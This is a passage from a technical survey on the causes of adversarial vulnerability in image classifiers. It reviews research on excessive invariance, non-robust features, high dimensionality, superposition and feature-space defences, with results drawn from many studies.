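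Resistance to small perturbations can make excessive invariance worse. A classifier that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly stable but ignores everything. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a less extreme example, a digit classifier that first turns pixels with brightness above 0.5 white and all others black. A perturbation of 0.3 can't turn a pixel with brightness 0.1 white, which makes the classifier hard to attack. But the classifier also ignores a stroke with brightness 0.45, even if the stroke turns a 1 into a 4.

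*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) traces the trade-off to how researchers measure the size of a change. In one example, an L2 perturbation of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible. A network that ignores every change of that length will miss the pineapple, but with a smaller limit it may still react to harmless noise. The paper proves that finding a distance that always matches human labels is as hard as solving the classification task.

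They then altered handwritten digits to change their class while keeping the changes within the usual size limits. For each test digit, they searched the training images for a similar digit of another class, allowing small rotations, shifts and other adjustments, and moved the test digit towards it as far as the limit allowed. With an L-infinity limit of 0.4, at least 70% of the 40 human judges agreed on a new label for 37 of 100 images. They did so for 88% of the 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand.

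On the 37 images whose label had changed, an undefended network agreed with the judges 51% of the time, and an adversarially trained one agreed 16% of the time. With a limit of 0.3, the rates were 33% and 0%, though on only 21 images. Networks trained against larger perturbations agreed with people less often.

One network even had a proof that at least 87% of its answers on the test set were correct and would stay the same under any perturbation up to 0.4, yet it agreed with people on only 12% of the hand-altered images. The proof is valid, but it assumes that the true label never changes within the 0.4 range.

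Such a network can still do well on the test set because some cues are too robust. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and survives perturbations of 0.4, but it doesn't define an 8. Tramèr and colleagues found that training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the excessive invariance of adversarially trained networks, though those networks still did worse than the undefended one.

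These perturbations are about ten times as large as the 8/255 commonly used for CIFAR-10. The evidence from photographs is mixed. Balasubramanian and colleagues blended an original photograph with pairs of altered images their method had made from it, and measured the network's confidence in the original class across all the blends. Adversarial training raised average confidence from 0.56 to 0.83 for a ResNet-50, but lowered it from 0.68 to 0.59 for DeiT-S, a transformer.

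### Metamers

Metamers are inputs that differ physically but that a system processes as equivalent. *MAME* (2026) describes the search for them as a widely adopted way to bring models closer to human vision. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) generated metamers by adjusting random noise until one layer of a network responded almost exactly as it did to a natural image. They then asked people to sort the metamers into 16 categories. People did this easily with metamers from the early layers. With metamers from the last layers of all ten standard vision networks tested, they did little better than chance, and many of the images looked like noise.

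The same thing happened with networks trained to match different crops of the same image, without category labels, so category-only training can't be the sole cause of excessive invariance. Other networks usually failed to recognise a network's metamers too. This means that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network and not required by the task.

Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise, while training with random noise of the same size did not. This doesn't necessarily contradict the digit experiments, because a network's hidden features can change in response to a new stroke while its final decision stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues tested whether the decision stayed the same after a limited change, whereas Feather and colleagues matched the responses of an entire layer and put no limit on the change.

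More robust networks didn't reliably have more recognisable metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. One blurred its signals before reducing their resolution, and the other began with fixed filters modelled on the primary visual cortex and added noise to their responses during training. The first network's metamers were much easier for people to recognise, mainly those from its intermediate layers.

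## Do brittle features come from the data and not from the loss?

Gradient descent can produce a brittle network even when a robust one fits the data equally well. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, instead attributes brittleness to the data. In their view, images contain patterns that people can't make out but that predict the label well, and a small perturbation can reverse them. Training rewards only accuracy, so these patterns are as useful for classification as a tail or a pair of ears, and a classifier that uses them is working as intended.

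### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A hidden feature, once scaled, is one example. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, they define two quantities:

- The usefulness of f is E[y × f(x)], the average of the label times the feature.
- The robust usefulness of f is E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)], the same average after an attacker has applied the worst allowed perturbation to each image.

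A useful, non-robust feature has positive usefulness but negative robust usefulness. In the earlier two-number example, where x1 is 1 or −1 and x2 is a hundredth of x1, the features x1 and 100 × x2 both have a usefulness of 1. If an attacker can change each number by 0.1, the robust usefulness of x1 is 0.9 and that of 100 × x2 is −9.

A network can ignore x2 in that example without losing accuracy, but with other data it can't. Ilyas and colleagues also analyse data in which each class is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud of points. Suppose x1 averages 1 or −1, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1, while x2 averages 0.1 or −0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.01. Then x1 alone identifies the class 84% of the time, and x2 alone almost always does. The most accurate classifier weights each number by its mean divided by its variance, which gives x1 a weight of 1 and x2 a weight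 of 1,000. A typical positive example, (1, 0.1), scores 101, but lowering x2 by 0.11 brings the score to −9. This brittle classifier does best under any loss that measures only accuracy.

### Training on "robustified" images

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the data matter by changing the training images and keeping the training method. They first made a robust network by training a ResNet-50 adversarially on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they took another at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps to bring its penultimate features in the robust network close to those of the first image. They gave the resulting image the first image's label. Patterns left over from the random starting image can't predict this label, so the useful patterns should mostly be those that the robust network responds to.

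They trained a new network on these "robustified" images in the standard way and tested it on ordinary photographs. As a control, they built images from the features of a standard network.

| Training | Unaltered test images | L2 attack, 0.25 | L2 attack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Standard, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
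| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Gradient masking probably doesn't explain the gain, because attacks with up to 2,500 steps and a different loss lowered accuracy by no more than 2 points.

Standard training with the same kind of loss gave 4.49% robust accuracy on one set of images and 48.20% on another, which counts against blaming cross-entropy alone. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, their reply to critics, the same researchers (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) call the robustified images a counterexample to any claim that some ingredient of training produces vulnerability regardless of the dataset.

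But the information about which patterns are robust came from the adversarially trained network that shaped the images, not from the labels. And the new network was still far less robust than the adversarially trained one.

### Learning from wrong labels

The other experiment tests whether brittle patterns predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image by at most 0.5 in L2 distance, until a standard network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, and then relabeled it as that class. To a person, the resulting images look like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. The researchers trained a new network on these images and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

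With wrong classes chosen at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. A harder version replaced each class with the next one in the list, so every cat was labelled "deer". The visible content is then misleading, because a network that learns to call cat shapes "deer" will get real cats wrong. The network trained on these labels still gave the correct label for 43.7% of the test images and the shifted label for only 16.2%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the accuracies were 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with shifted ones.

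The result reversed when the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network. The new network gave the correct label 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5% of the time, so it had learned from the visible content.

The perturbations therefore contain information about the target class that also applies to unmodified photographs. This could explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted labels, and the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from those labels.

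### Labels don't say which pattern to use

This evidence doesn't rule out category-only training as a cause. A network can learn brittle patterns because the data contains them, but a category label doesn't specify which of several predictive patterns the network should use. Ilyas and colleagues make much the same point, since the loss in their framework doesn't distinguish robust features from non-robust ones. They also give a two-dimensional example in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, yet any standard loss produces a brittle one. They conclude that robust models will need human priors built into their training, which is close to a call for better specification.

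The two views disagree about what brittle features are, and so about whether a better training target could replace them without lowering accuracy. It could if the network learns them only because the loss leaves its hidden features unconstrained, but not if they carry information that nothing else in the image provides, as in the Gaussian example.

### Bugs as well as features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that contain no useful pattern. Each attack was designed to make one network choose a wrong target class while ten others, trained the same way from different random starting weights, still gave the right answer. With an L-infinity limit of 8/255, these attacks succeeded 98.6% of the time on the original network but only 0.8% on a newly trained one. Ordinary PGD attacks succeeded 99.6% and 52.1% of the time, respectively.

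These examples were also useless for learning. When Nakkiran repeated the shifted-label experiment with L2 perturbations, a new network trained on them classified 2.8% of test images correctly, compared with 33.2% for one trained on ordinary PGD examples. The ordinary attacks gave a weaker result than in the original experiment. With L-infinity perturbations, the new network gave the correct label for 23.7% of images and the shifted label for 40.4%, so the visible content outweighed the brittle patterns.

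Nakkiran also showed that a network can be brittle even when the data contain no brittle pattern. Each image in this example is all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier withstands any perturbation of up to 0.9 per pixel value. A ResNet-18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a perturbation of 0.01. The network had been robust after one pass through the data, and became brittle as the function it learned grew steep enough to fit the wrong labels.

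The definition of a non-robust feature also has problems. Nakkiran calls it vacuous because every robust feature has a non-robust twin that agrees with it on all the data, as x1 and 100 × x2 do. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, adds that a useless feature can contaminate a useful one. Suppose x3 is a third number, equal to 0.001 or −0.001 at random. Then x1 + 1,000 × x3 still correlates with the label because of x1, but a tiny change to x3 reverses it. This sum meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, even though its brittle part is unrelated to the class. However, this kind of feature cannot explain the result of the shifted-label experiment, because a new network would learn nothing about the class from changes to x3.

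Robust cues might also explain part of the success with wrong labels. An attack towards "dog" could add a faint, visibly dog-like trace, and nothing in randomly labelled data counteracts it. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh trained a linear classifier on the randomly relabelled images using only ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% on normal test images, while the CIFAR-10 network reached 63.3% (the 88% that Goh uses for comparison is the ImageNet figure). Robust cues could thus account for at least a quarter of the network's accuracy above chance. With shifted labels, the same test gave 6.81%, which is below chance, so the shifted-label result is the more trustworthy of the two.

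Engstrom and colleagues claim that fixing bugs won't remove the vulnerability as long as networks also rely on useful brittle patterns. In their reply, they say they did not mean to claim that adversarial examples can't be bugs or that the dataset alone causes them. The shifted-label experiment supports this narrower claim well, but it doesn't measure how much of the vulnerability comes from each source.

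### How many attacks exploit bugs?

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure what proportion of attacks exploit quirks of a single network, which they call adversarial bugs. They checked how much each successful attack on one network changed the average output of four other networks with the same architecture and training data but different starting weights. They then divided this change by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the other networks also respond as if the image had changed class, while a score near 0 means that the attack exploits a bug.

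The table counts scores below 0.1 as bugs. The network is a ResNet-50 with standard training on CIFAR-10.

| L-infinity limit | Accuracy under attack | Bugs among successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Most of the weakest successful attacks therefore use bugs, while almost none do at the usual limit of 8/255. Nakkiran's attack still found bugs easily at 8/255, so they aren't necessarily rare there, but ordinary gradient attacks of that size tend to find shared patterns first.

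The two kinds of weakness also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that keeps the loss low even when the network's weights shift slightly, reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1%. But it left the shared patterns as brittle as before. The average perturbation needed to alter them stayed at 0.013, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network.

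The score measures whether an attack transfers, but an attack can transfer without exploiting a pattern that predicts the label. For example, the shared perturbations that Vardi and colleagues studied work even when the labels are random and no pattern predicts them. Crawford and colleagues partly address this problem by confirming that a new network also learns almost nothing from attacks that don't transfer. But this doesn't show how many of the attacks that do transfer exploit patterns that predict the label.

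### Robust and brittle features are entangled

Crawford and colleagues also repeated the experiment with robustified images, and the benefit disappeared under stronger attacks. Robust accuracy was 42.2% at an L-infinity limit of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, while adversarial training gave 83.2% and 61.6% at the same limits. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) had interpreted this sort of gap as a sign that robust features alone don't make a network robust. It also proposes a stricter test, in which a feature counts as useful only if it gives good representations under several learning methods, including supervised classification, and it concludes that non-robust features are not real features.

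Crawford and colleagues explain the gap differently. If the network had learned only robust features, most of the attacks that beat it at 8/255 should have been bugs, but fewer than 10% were. The network had apparently learned brittle patterns again from images designed to exclude them. When they used its features to build another set of images, the results looked more like those from a standard network than those from a robust one. They conclude that the data don't uniquely determine the features, which also depend on how a network processes the images. This favours the claim that category-only training underdetermines the features, because a network could still learn brittle ones from carefully filtered images and their labels.

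Filtering brittle patterns out of the data may fail because they are parts of the robust ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) suggests that a robust feature might respond to the shape of a whole dog, while a brittle one responds to the texture of its nose. Removing every dog's nose from the data would also damage the robust pattern.

To test this, they trained a network on randomly relabelled adversarial images, which should have taught it only brittle features. They then tested it on robustified images, where only robust features should help. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the network would do no better than chance. It scored 21% to 23% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, and 24% to 31% on nine ImageNet classes, where chance is 11%. With shifted labels, which guard against Goh's leakage, it scored 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10 and 22%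 to 24% on ImageNet. The evidence for entanglement is therefore fairly clear on ImageNet but slight on CIFAR-10.

The test assumes that robustified images contain no separate brittle patterns. If some survive the filtering, they could raise these scores without any entanglement.

Entanglement would make it harder to tell whether brittleness comes from the data or from training, because the same cues can produce robust or brittle features. In feature averaging, for example, each cue is robust by itself, but the network becomes brittle by adding them up.

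### What do brittle patterns contribute to accuracy?

Evidence from medicine suggests that networks lose useful information when they give up brittle patterns. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the random-label experiment on five collections of small medical images, with perturbations of up to 4/255. The new networks did well above chance on all five. Average accuracy per class was 59.24% on tissue slides, where chance is 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where chance is 50%. Mouton and colleagues go too far in attributing this to non-robust features alone, because they used random labels and Goh had shown that robust cues can leak into such data.

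They also compared standard networks with adversarially trained ones, on normal test images and on images with corruptions such as blur, noise and altered contrast. The table shows the results for the tissue slides and the retinal scans.

| Images and training | Unaltered | Corrupted | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, standard | 88.55% | 24.89% | 0% |
| Tissue slides, adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% | 57.45% |
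| Retinal scans, standard | 82.90% | 27.72% | 0% |
| Retinal scans, adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% | 59.00% |

The standard networks did better on unaltered images, which fits the view that brittle patterns carry information. But they did worse on corrupted images in four of the five collections, so these patterns are useful mainly when new images closely resemble the training images. Training the standard networks on corrupted images might have narrowed the gap, but Mouton and colleagues note that they didn't do this.

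Brittle patterns may also mislead a network on unaltered natural images. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. On 10.0% of them only the standard network was right, and on 4.3% only the robust one was. Removing fine detail from the second group let the standard network classify 31.8% of it correctly. Zhang and colleagues infer that brittle cues had been overriding the visible evidence. The effect is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because two separately trained networks will disagree on some photographs anyway, and the standard network's accuracy on the second group was zero by selection, so changing the images could only raise it.

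### Does high dimension make vulnerability unavoidable?

Another explanation is that the vulnerability comes from the data, simply because images consist of so many numbers. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove a version of this for two classes whose points fill two balls of radius 1. Suppose the centres are 0.1 apart. In two dimensions the balls overlap almost completely, so no classifier could do well. But in high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any flat surface through its centre. With 3,072 dimensions and evenly spread points, a boundary halfway between the centres classifies at least 98.9% of points correctly. Yet a perturbation of length 0.1 in the right direction can make it misclassify at least 98.9% of points. A random perturbation of up to the same length causes an error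 at most 4.2% of the time.

This result explains why testing with random noise can miss a serious weakness. It doesn't show that image classifiers must be vulnerable, because the proof assumes that the classes nearly coincide. Real photographs of cats and dogs may be much farther apart.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated the dimension of the region of inputs that a network assigns to one class with over 90% confidence. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, it was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 20 for natural images of a class. If a region fills nearly the whole space, every image is close to it. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher where these regions had fewer dimensions.

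However, the high measured dimension may be partly a result of brittleness rather than its cause. Salvatore and colleagues sampled each region by starting from random noise and changing it until the network was confident. A brittle network needs only a small change, so its samples stay nearly as spread out as the noise, which would raise the measured dimension.

Human vision is the simplest objection to the claim that high input dimension alone is enough to cause adversarial vulnerability. People see the same images, and the perturbations that fool networks don't fool them. This comparison is limited because nobody can compute gradients through a person's visual system to find the perturbations that would work best on people. But Ilyas and colleagues point out that adversarially trained networks are also reasonably robust on standard datasets, even though the input dimension is the same.

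## Does packing many features into few neurons make them easy to attack?

Brittle features might also arise because a layer has too few neurons. A layer with 512 neurons may need to represent far more than 512 useful properties of a picture, and it can store the extra ones only by letting them overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call this superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In this line of research, a feature is a property of the input, such as a floppy ear, that a layer stores as a direction. A feature can be spread over several neurons, each of which can also contribute to other features.

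### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to store three features that are equally important and equally rare. The best arrangement is three directions 120 degrees apart:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer stores an input by adding the directions of the features that are present, each multiplied by its strength. To read a feature back, the network multiplies each neuron's value by the matching entry of that feature's direction and adds the results. If only A is present, with strength 1, the neurons hold (1, 0), and the readings for A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The false readings for B and C are called interference. A ReLU sets them to zero, so the network recovers the input exactly.

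If A and B are both present, the neurons hold (0.5, 0.87) and the readout for each feature is 0.5 instead of 1. Packing therefore works well only when features are sparse, meaning few are present at once.

With more features, an attacker can make many small interferences add up. If 100 features share 20 neurons and their directions are spread evenly, the typical overlap between two directions is about 0.2, positive or negative. To fake an absent feature, the attacker shifts each of the other 99 by 0.05, upward where the overlap is positive and downward where it is negative. The false reading is 99 × 0.05 × 0.2, or about 1, as if the feature were fully present. If each shift were up or down at random, the false reading would typically be only 0.1, which the network can remove by subtracting a small constant before the ReLU.

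The 99 shifts together have an L2 length of about 0.5. Without overlap, a perturbation of that length could change a reading by at most 0.5. Packing n features evenly into m dimensions multiplies the largest possible effect on a reading by √(n/m), which is about 2.2 here.

### Toy models that rebuild their input

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer neurons and then reconstruct the list. They controlled superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons, by varying how often features were present. The network stored only as many features as it had neurons when most features were present most of the time, but it stored more when features were rare.

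They then attacked these networks with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. More training data wouldn't necessarily help, because packing features together can remain the best solution even with unlimited data. But they were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

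Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained 30 networks, each with 100 features and 20 neurons, on data of varying sparsity. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, but it dipped when the networks stored features in opposite pairs, perhaps because each feature then overlaps with only one other, so small shifts have little chance to add up.

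They also changed how robust the networks were and measured superposition. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and standard networks had about twice as much interference as adversarially trained ones. However, the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

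Gorton and Lewis argue that the damage compounds across layers, because the features an attack disturbs in one layer are inputs to the next. In the idealised example with 100 features and 20 neurons, five such layers could raise the factor from 2.2 to as much as 56.

Their tests on real networks used ResNet-18 classifiers trained on ImageNet, one in the standard way and others against L2 attacks of increasing size. Nobody can count the features in a real network directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of learned features. The more robust the classifier, the more accurately an autoencoder could rebuild its activity with the same number of features. They take this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no other hypothesis. Another possible explanation is that adversarial training makes a layer's activity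 vary in fewer dimensions, which would also make it easier to rebuild.

PGD attacks raised the average number of active features in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128. This fits the idea that strong attacks work by disturbing many features at once. But an autoencoder may also need more features to describe any activity unlike its training data. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition in a real network, so they couldn't test whether reducing it would make the network more robust.

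### When does overlap mislead a classifier?

A classifier only has to give the correct class the highest logit, not rebuild its input, and some kinds of overlap don't interfere with that. Suppose the input lists the evidence for each of three classes, A, B and C, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. If the network stores the classes in two dimensions, as directions 120 degrees apart, each logit equals 1.5 times the evidence for that class minus half of the total evidence. The amount subtracted is the same for all three logits, so the correct class always has the highest logit and the network has no adversarial examples.

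A fourth class changes this. Suppose the four directions are 90 degrees apart, so that class 3 is opposite class 1 and class 4 is opposite class 2. If the evidence is (1, 0.8, 0, 0), the logits are (1, 0.8, −1, −0.8) and the network correctly predicts class 1. Raising only the evidence for class 3, to 0.3, lowers the first logit to 0.7, and the network predicts class 2 even though class 1 still has the most evidence.

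Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained networks on this kind of task with cross-entropy. One linear layer squeezes the evidence for k classes into m numbers, and a second turns those into logits. The L2 perturbation that most favours a target class t over the source class s is proportional to

W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

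where W_e is the first layer's weights and w_s and w_t are the readout weights of the two classes. PGD attacks pointed in nearly the same direction as this formula, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. That isn't surprising in a linear network, because the gradient of the gap between the two logits is the same formula.

Removing the superposition is a better test. When m equalled k, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. In an independent replication with m = 2, robust accuracy fell from 100% with two classes to 18.7% with eight. Stevinson and colleagues also forced one class's direction to be perpendicular to the others, and attacks between the remaining classes then did not change the evidence for that class.

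Superposition could also explain why attacks transfer between networks. When certain kinds of evidence tend to occur together, separately trained networks arrange their features in similar ways. Attacks transferred 5% of the time when the evidence for each class was independent, and 98% of the time when the correlations were strongest.

To test image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the layer before the readout in vision transformers, which process a picture as a set of patches. For each successful attack, they measured how strongly it pushed the image towards every class other than the source and target. They then compared this with the pushes predicted from the readout weights alone. The results for CIFAR-10 were:

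| Hidden features before the readout | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 58.7% | 79.0% | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| Average overlap between classes (absolute cosine) | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Correlation between predicted and measured pushes | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

The pattern was similar on three other image datasets. But when the network has two hidden features, the correlation is high partly because all ten logits are weighted sums of the same two numbers. An attack that changes two logits therefore usually changes the others too, whatever made the network vulnerable.

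Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers have far more than ten hidden features, so the last column is the most relevant to them. Its average overlap of 0.12 is close to the 0.11 of the simplex that appears in neural collapse. In a simplex, every pair of classes overlaps equally, so the overlaps cancel, as they do for three directions 120 degrees apart. The networks that Su and colleagues attacked had collapsed to a simplex, yet their accuracy under attack was 0%. Interference between classes at the readout can't explain that result, so if superposition was responsible, it must have been among features in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability.

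Strong weight decay produced a similar effect without a narrowed layer. As weight decay increased, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The researchers suggest that standard regularisation may inadvertently create vulnerabilities, whereas Tanay and Griffin found that weight decay made LeNet harder to attack. The correlation can't resolve this disagreement, because it describes which classes an attack disturbs, not how large the attack must be.

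### Why does adversarial training reduce superposition?

Adversarial training lowers both vulnerability and superposition, but this doesn't prove that superposition caused the vulnerability. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network give up non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and less need to pack them.

To test this, Elimadi used the same toy model with 100 features and labelled 30 robust and 70 non-robust in advance. The robust features had strengths of up to 6 and the non-robust ones up to 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four sparsity levels, whereas standard training dropped none at the two highest levels.

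The match is perfect because the experiment makes any other result unlikely. At a sparsity of 0.9, the average input has a length of about 9.5, so an attack a tenth as long has a length of about 0.95, nearly five times the maximum strength of a non-robust feature. Such an attack can easily erase or fake one. The network also loses little by ignoring features this faint. Since its task is to reconstruct the input, "non-robust" here means weak, whereas Ilyas and colleagues used the term for patterns that predict a label.

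In this experiment, the features were fragile because they were faint, regardless of how the network stored them. Dropping them would make the network more robust and reduce superposition, even if superposition had done no harm. Interference did play a role in another of Elimadi's experiments. When all the features were equally strong, adversarial training still dropped more of them than standard training did, and it tended to drop those with more harmful interference.

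In toy models, changing sparsity or layer width changes vulnerability, and training for robustness changes how many features the network stores. In real networks, researchers have tested only the effect of robustness on superposition, and only through autoencoders.

### Casper's objections

In 2023, the interpretability researcher Stephen Casper raised several objections to the original toy-model result. One is that it shows only a correlation, since a network that has to learn more features may be easier to attack simply because the attacker has more features to exploit. The later experiment with one perpendicular class helps answer this objection for toy models, because it changed the overlap without changing the number of classes.

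Casper also doubted the measure of superposition, which divides the sum of the squared weights by the number of neurons. In a ReLU classifier without bias terms, multiplying a layer's weights by 10 raises this measure a hundredfold without changing any decisions. A commenter replied that the toy model uses the same weights to store features and to read them back, and has no softmax, so rescaling the weights would change its output and its loss. The commenter added that a finer measure that doesn't depend on scale gave broadly similar results. Casper accepted the clarification, but the objection still applies when the measure is used on ordinary classifiers.

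Casper's main objection was based on a 2022 study that found deep, narrow networks more robust than shallow, wide ones with the same performance and number of weights. Casper argued that the deep networks should be less robust if narrow layers have more superposition and superposition causes vulnerability. Another commenter saw no reason to expect more superposition in the deep networks if both kinds have the same number of neurons and learn the same features. Casper answered that a narrow layer has to carry more information per neuron than a wide one if both represent the same amount of information about an example.

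That answer counts against a simple rule that denser layers are more vulnerable. It is weaker evidence against interference as a mechanism. The comparison changes depth as well as width, and a thin layer may carry only part of what a wide one carries. The amount of information per neuron also doesn't determine how the feature directions overlap.

### Do real networks mix unrelated features?

More recent work questions how common superposition is. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the best-known evidence for it, from the image classifier InceptionV1. Improving the architecture, without changing the network's size or training data, made at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. When the network had less room, its neurons covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated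 things. Cammarata also estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons in language models contribute to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, but the same neuron can still serve unrelated purposes on different occasions. For example, one neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

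These findings weaken the case for superposition as a general account of neurons, but they don't rule out the attack. Superposition is useful only if interference is rare on ordinary inputs, so the theory also predicts a low rate of mixing there. An attacker, however, looks for combinations of features that ordinary inputs almost never contain.

Sparse activity doesn't distinguish the two views either. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describe neurons as sparse and predictable. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons language models need for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about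 twentyfold. The falling share means sparser activity, which makes neurons easier to study one at a time but also reduces the interference that superposition causes between features.

Features may also overlap outside the neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects little superposition in a transformer's neurons but something like it in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. If so, the outputs of neurons that each have one clear function could still overlap there.

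Even if Cammarata is right, a shortage of neurons could make a network brittle in another way. A neuron that covers many kinds of car might respond to the average of their cues, as in feature averaging, which Li and colleagues showed to be fragile. It is an open question whether broad neurons in real image classifiers do this.

### More targets need more room

According to the argument about category-only training, networks are vulnerable because training places too few requirements on their hidden features. Superposition suggests that too many requirements can also make them vulnerable. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with a separate target for every input feature, and the networks became vulnerable because they were fitting more targets than they had neurons. In the example with 100 features and 20 neurons, a loss that included only 20 of the features would let each of those have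 its own direction, and the factor of 2.2 would fall to 1.

Category labels can require far fewer dimensions. Ten classes fit into nine dimensions without harmful overlap, and a ResNet-18 has 512 hidden dimensions. But the network may still store many other features that help it distinguish the classes, so category-only training doesn't guarantee enough room to avoid such overlap.

Adding targets for an object's parts, position and background could therefore make a layer of fixed width easier to attack, if the network has to store features it would otherwise drop. Li and colleagues found that more detailed labels helped, but in their theoretical setting the cues were perpendicular and each could have its own neurons. If capacity is the limit, the benefit of detailed labels should shrink or reverse as layers get narrower. Researchers could test this by training networks of several widths on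 the same coarse and detailed labels, then comparing their robust accuracy on the coarse task.

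## Can the same category labels produce robust features?

Category labels are enough to produce much more robust features if training also changes the images. Researchers have also tried leaving the images unchanged and adding a loss on the hidden features, but the robustness reported for two well-known versions of this approach disappeared under better attacks.

### Pushing the classes apart

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, blame adversarial examples on classes that lie too close together in feature space. Their remedy, the prototype conformity loss, gives each class a centre, which training adjusts along with the network. For a picture of class y with hidden features h, the loss is

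‖h − c_y‖ − average over the other classes j of ( ‖h − c_j‖ + ‖c_y − c_j‖ )

where c_y and c_j are the centres. Minimising it moves the features towards their own centre and away from the others, and also moves the centres apart. Suppose two classes have centres at 0 and 10 on a line, and a picture of the class at 0 has its feature at 2. The loss is 2 − (8 + 10) = −16. Moving the feature to 0 lowers it to −20.

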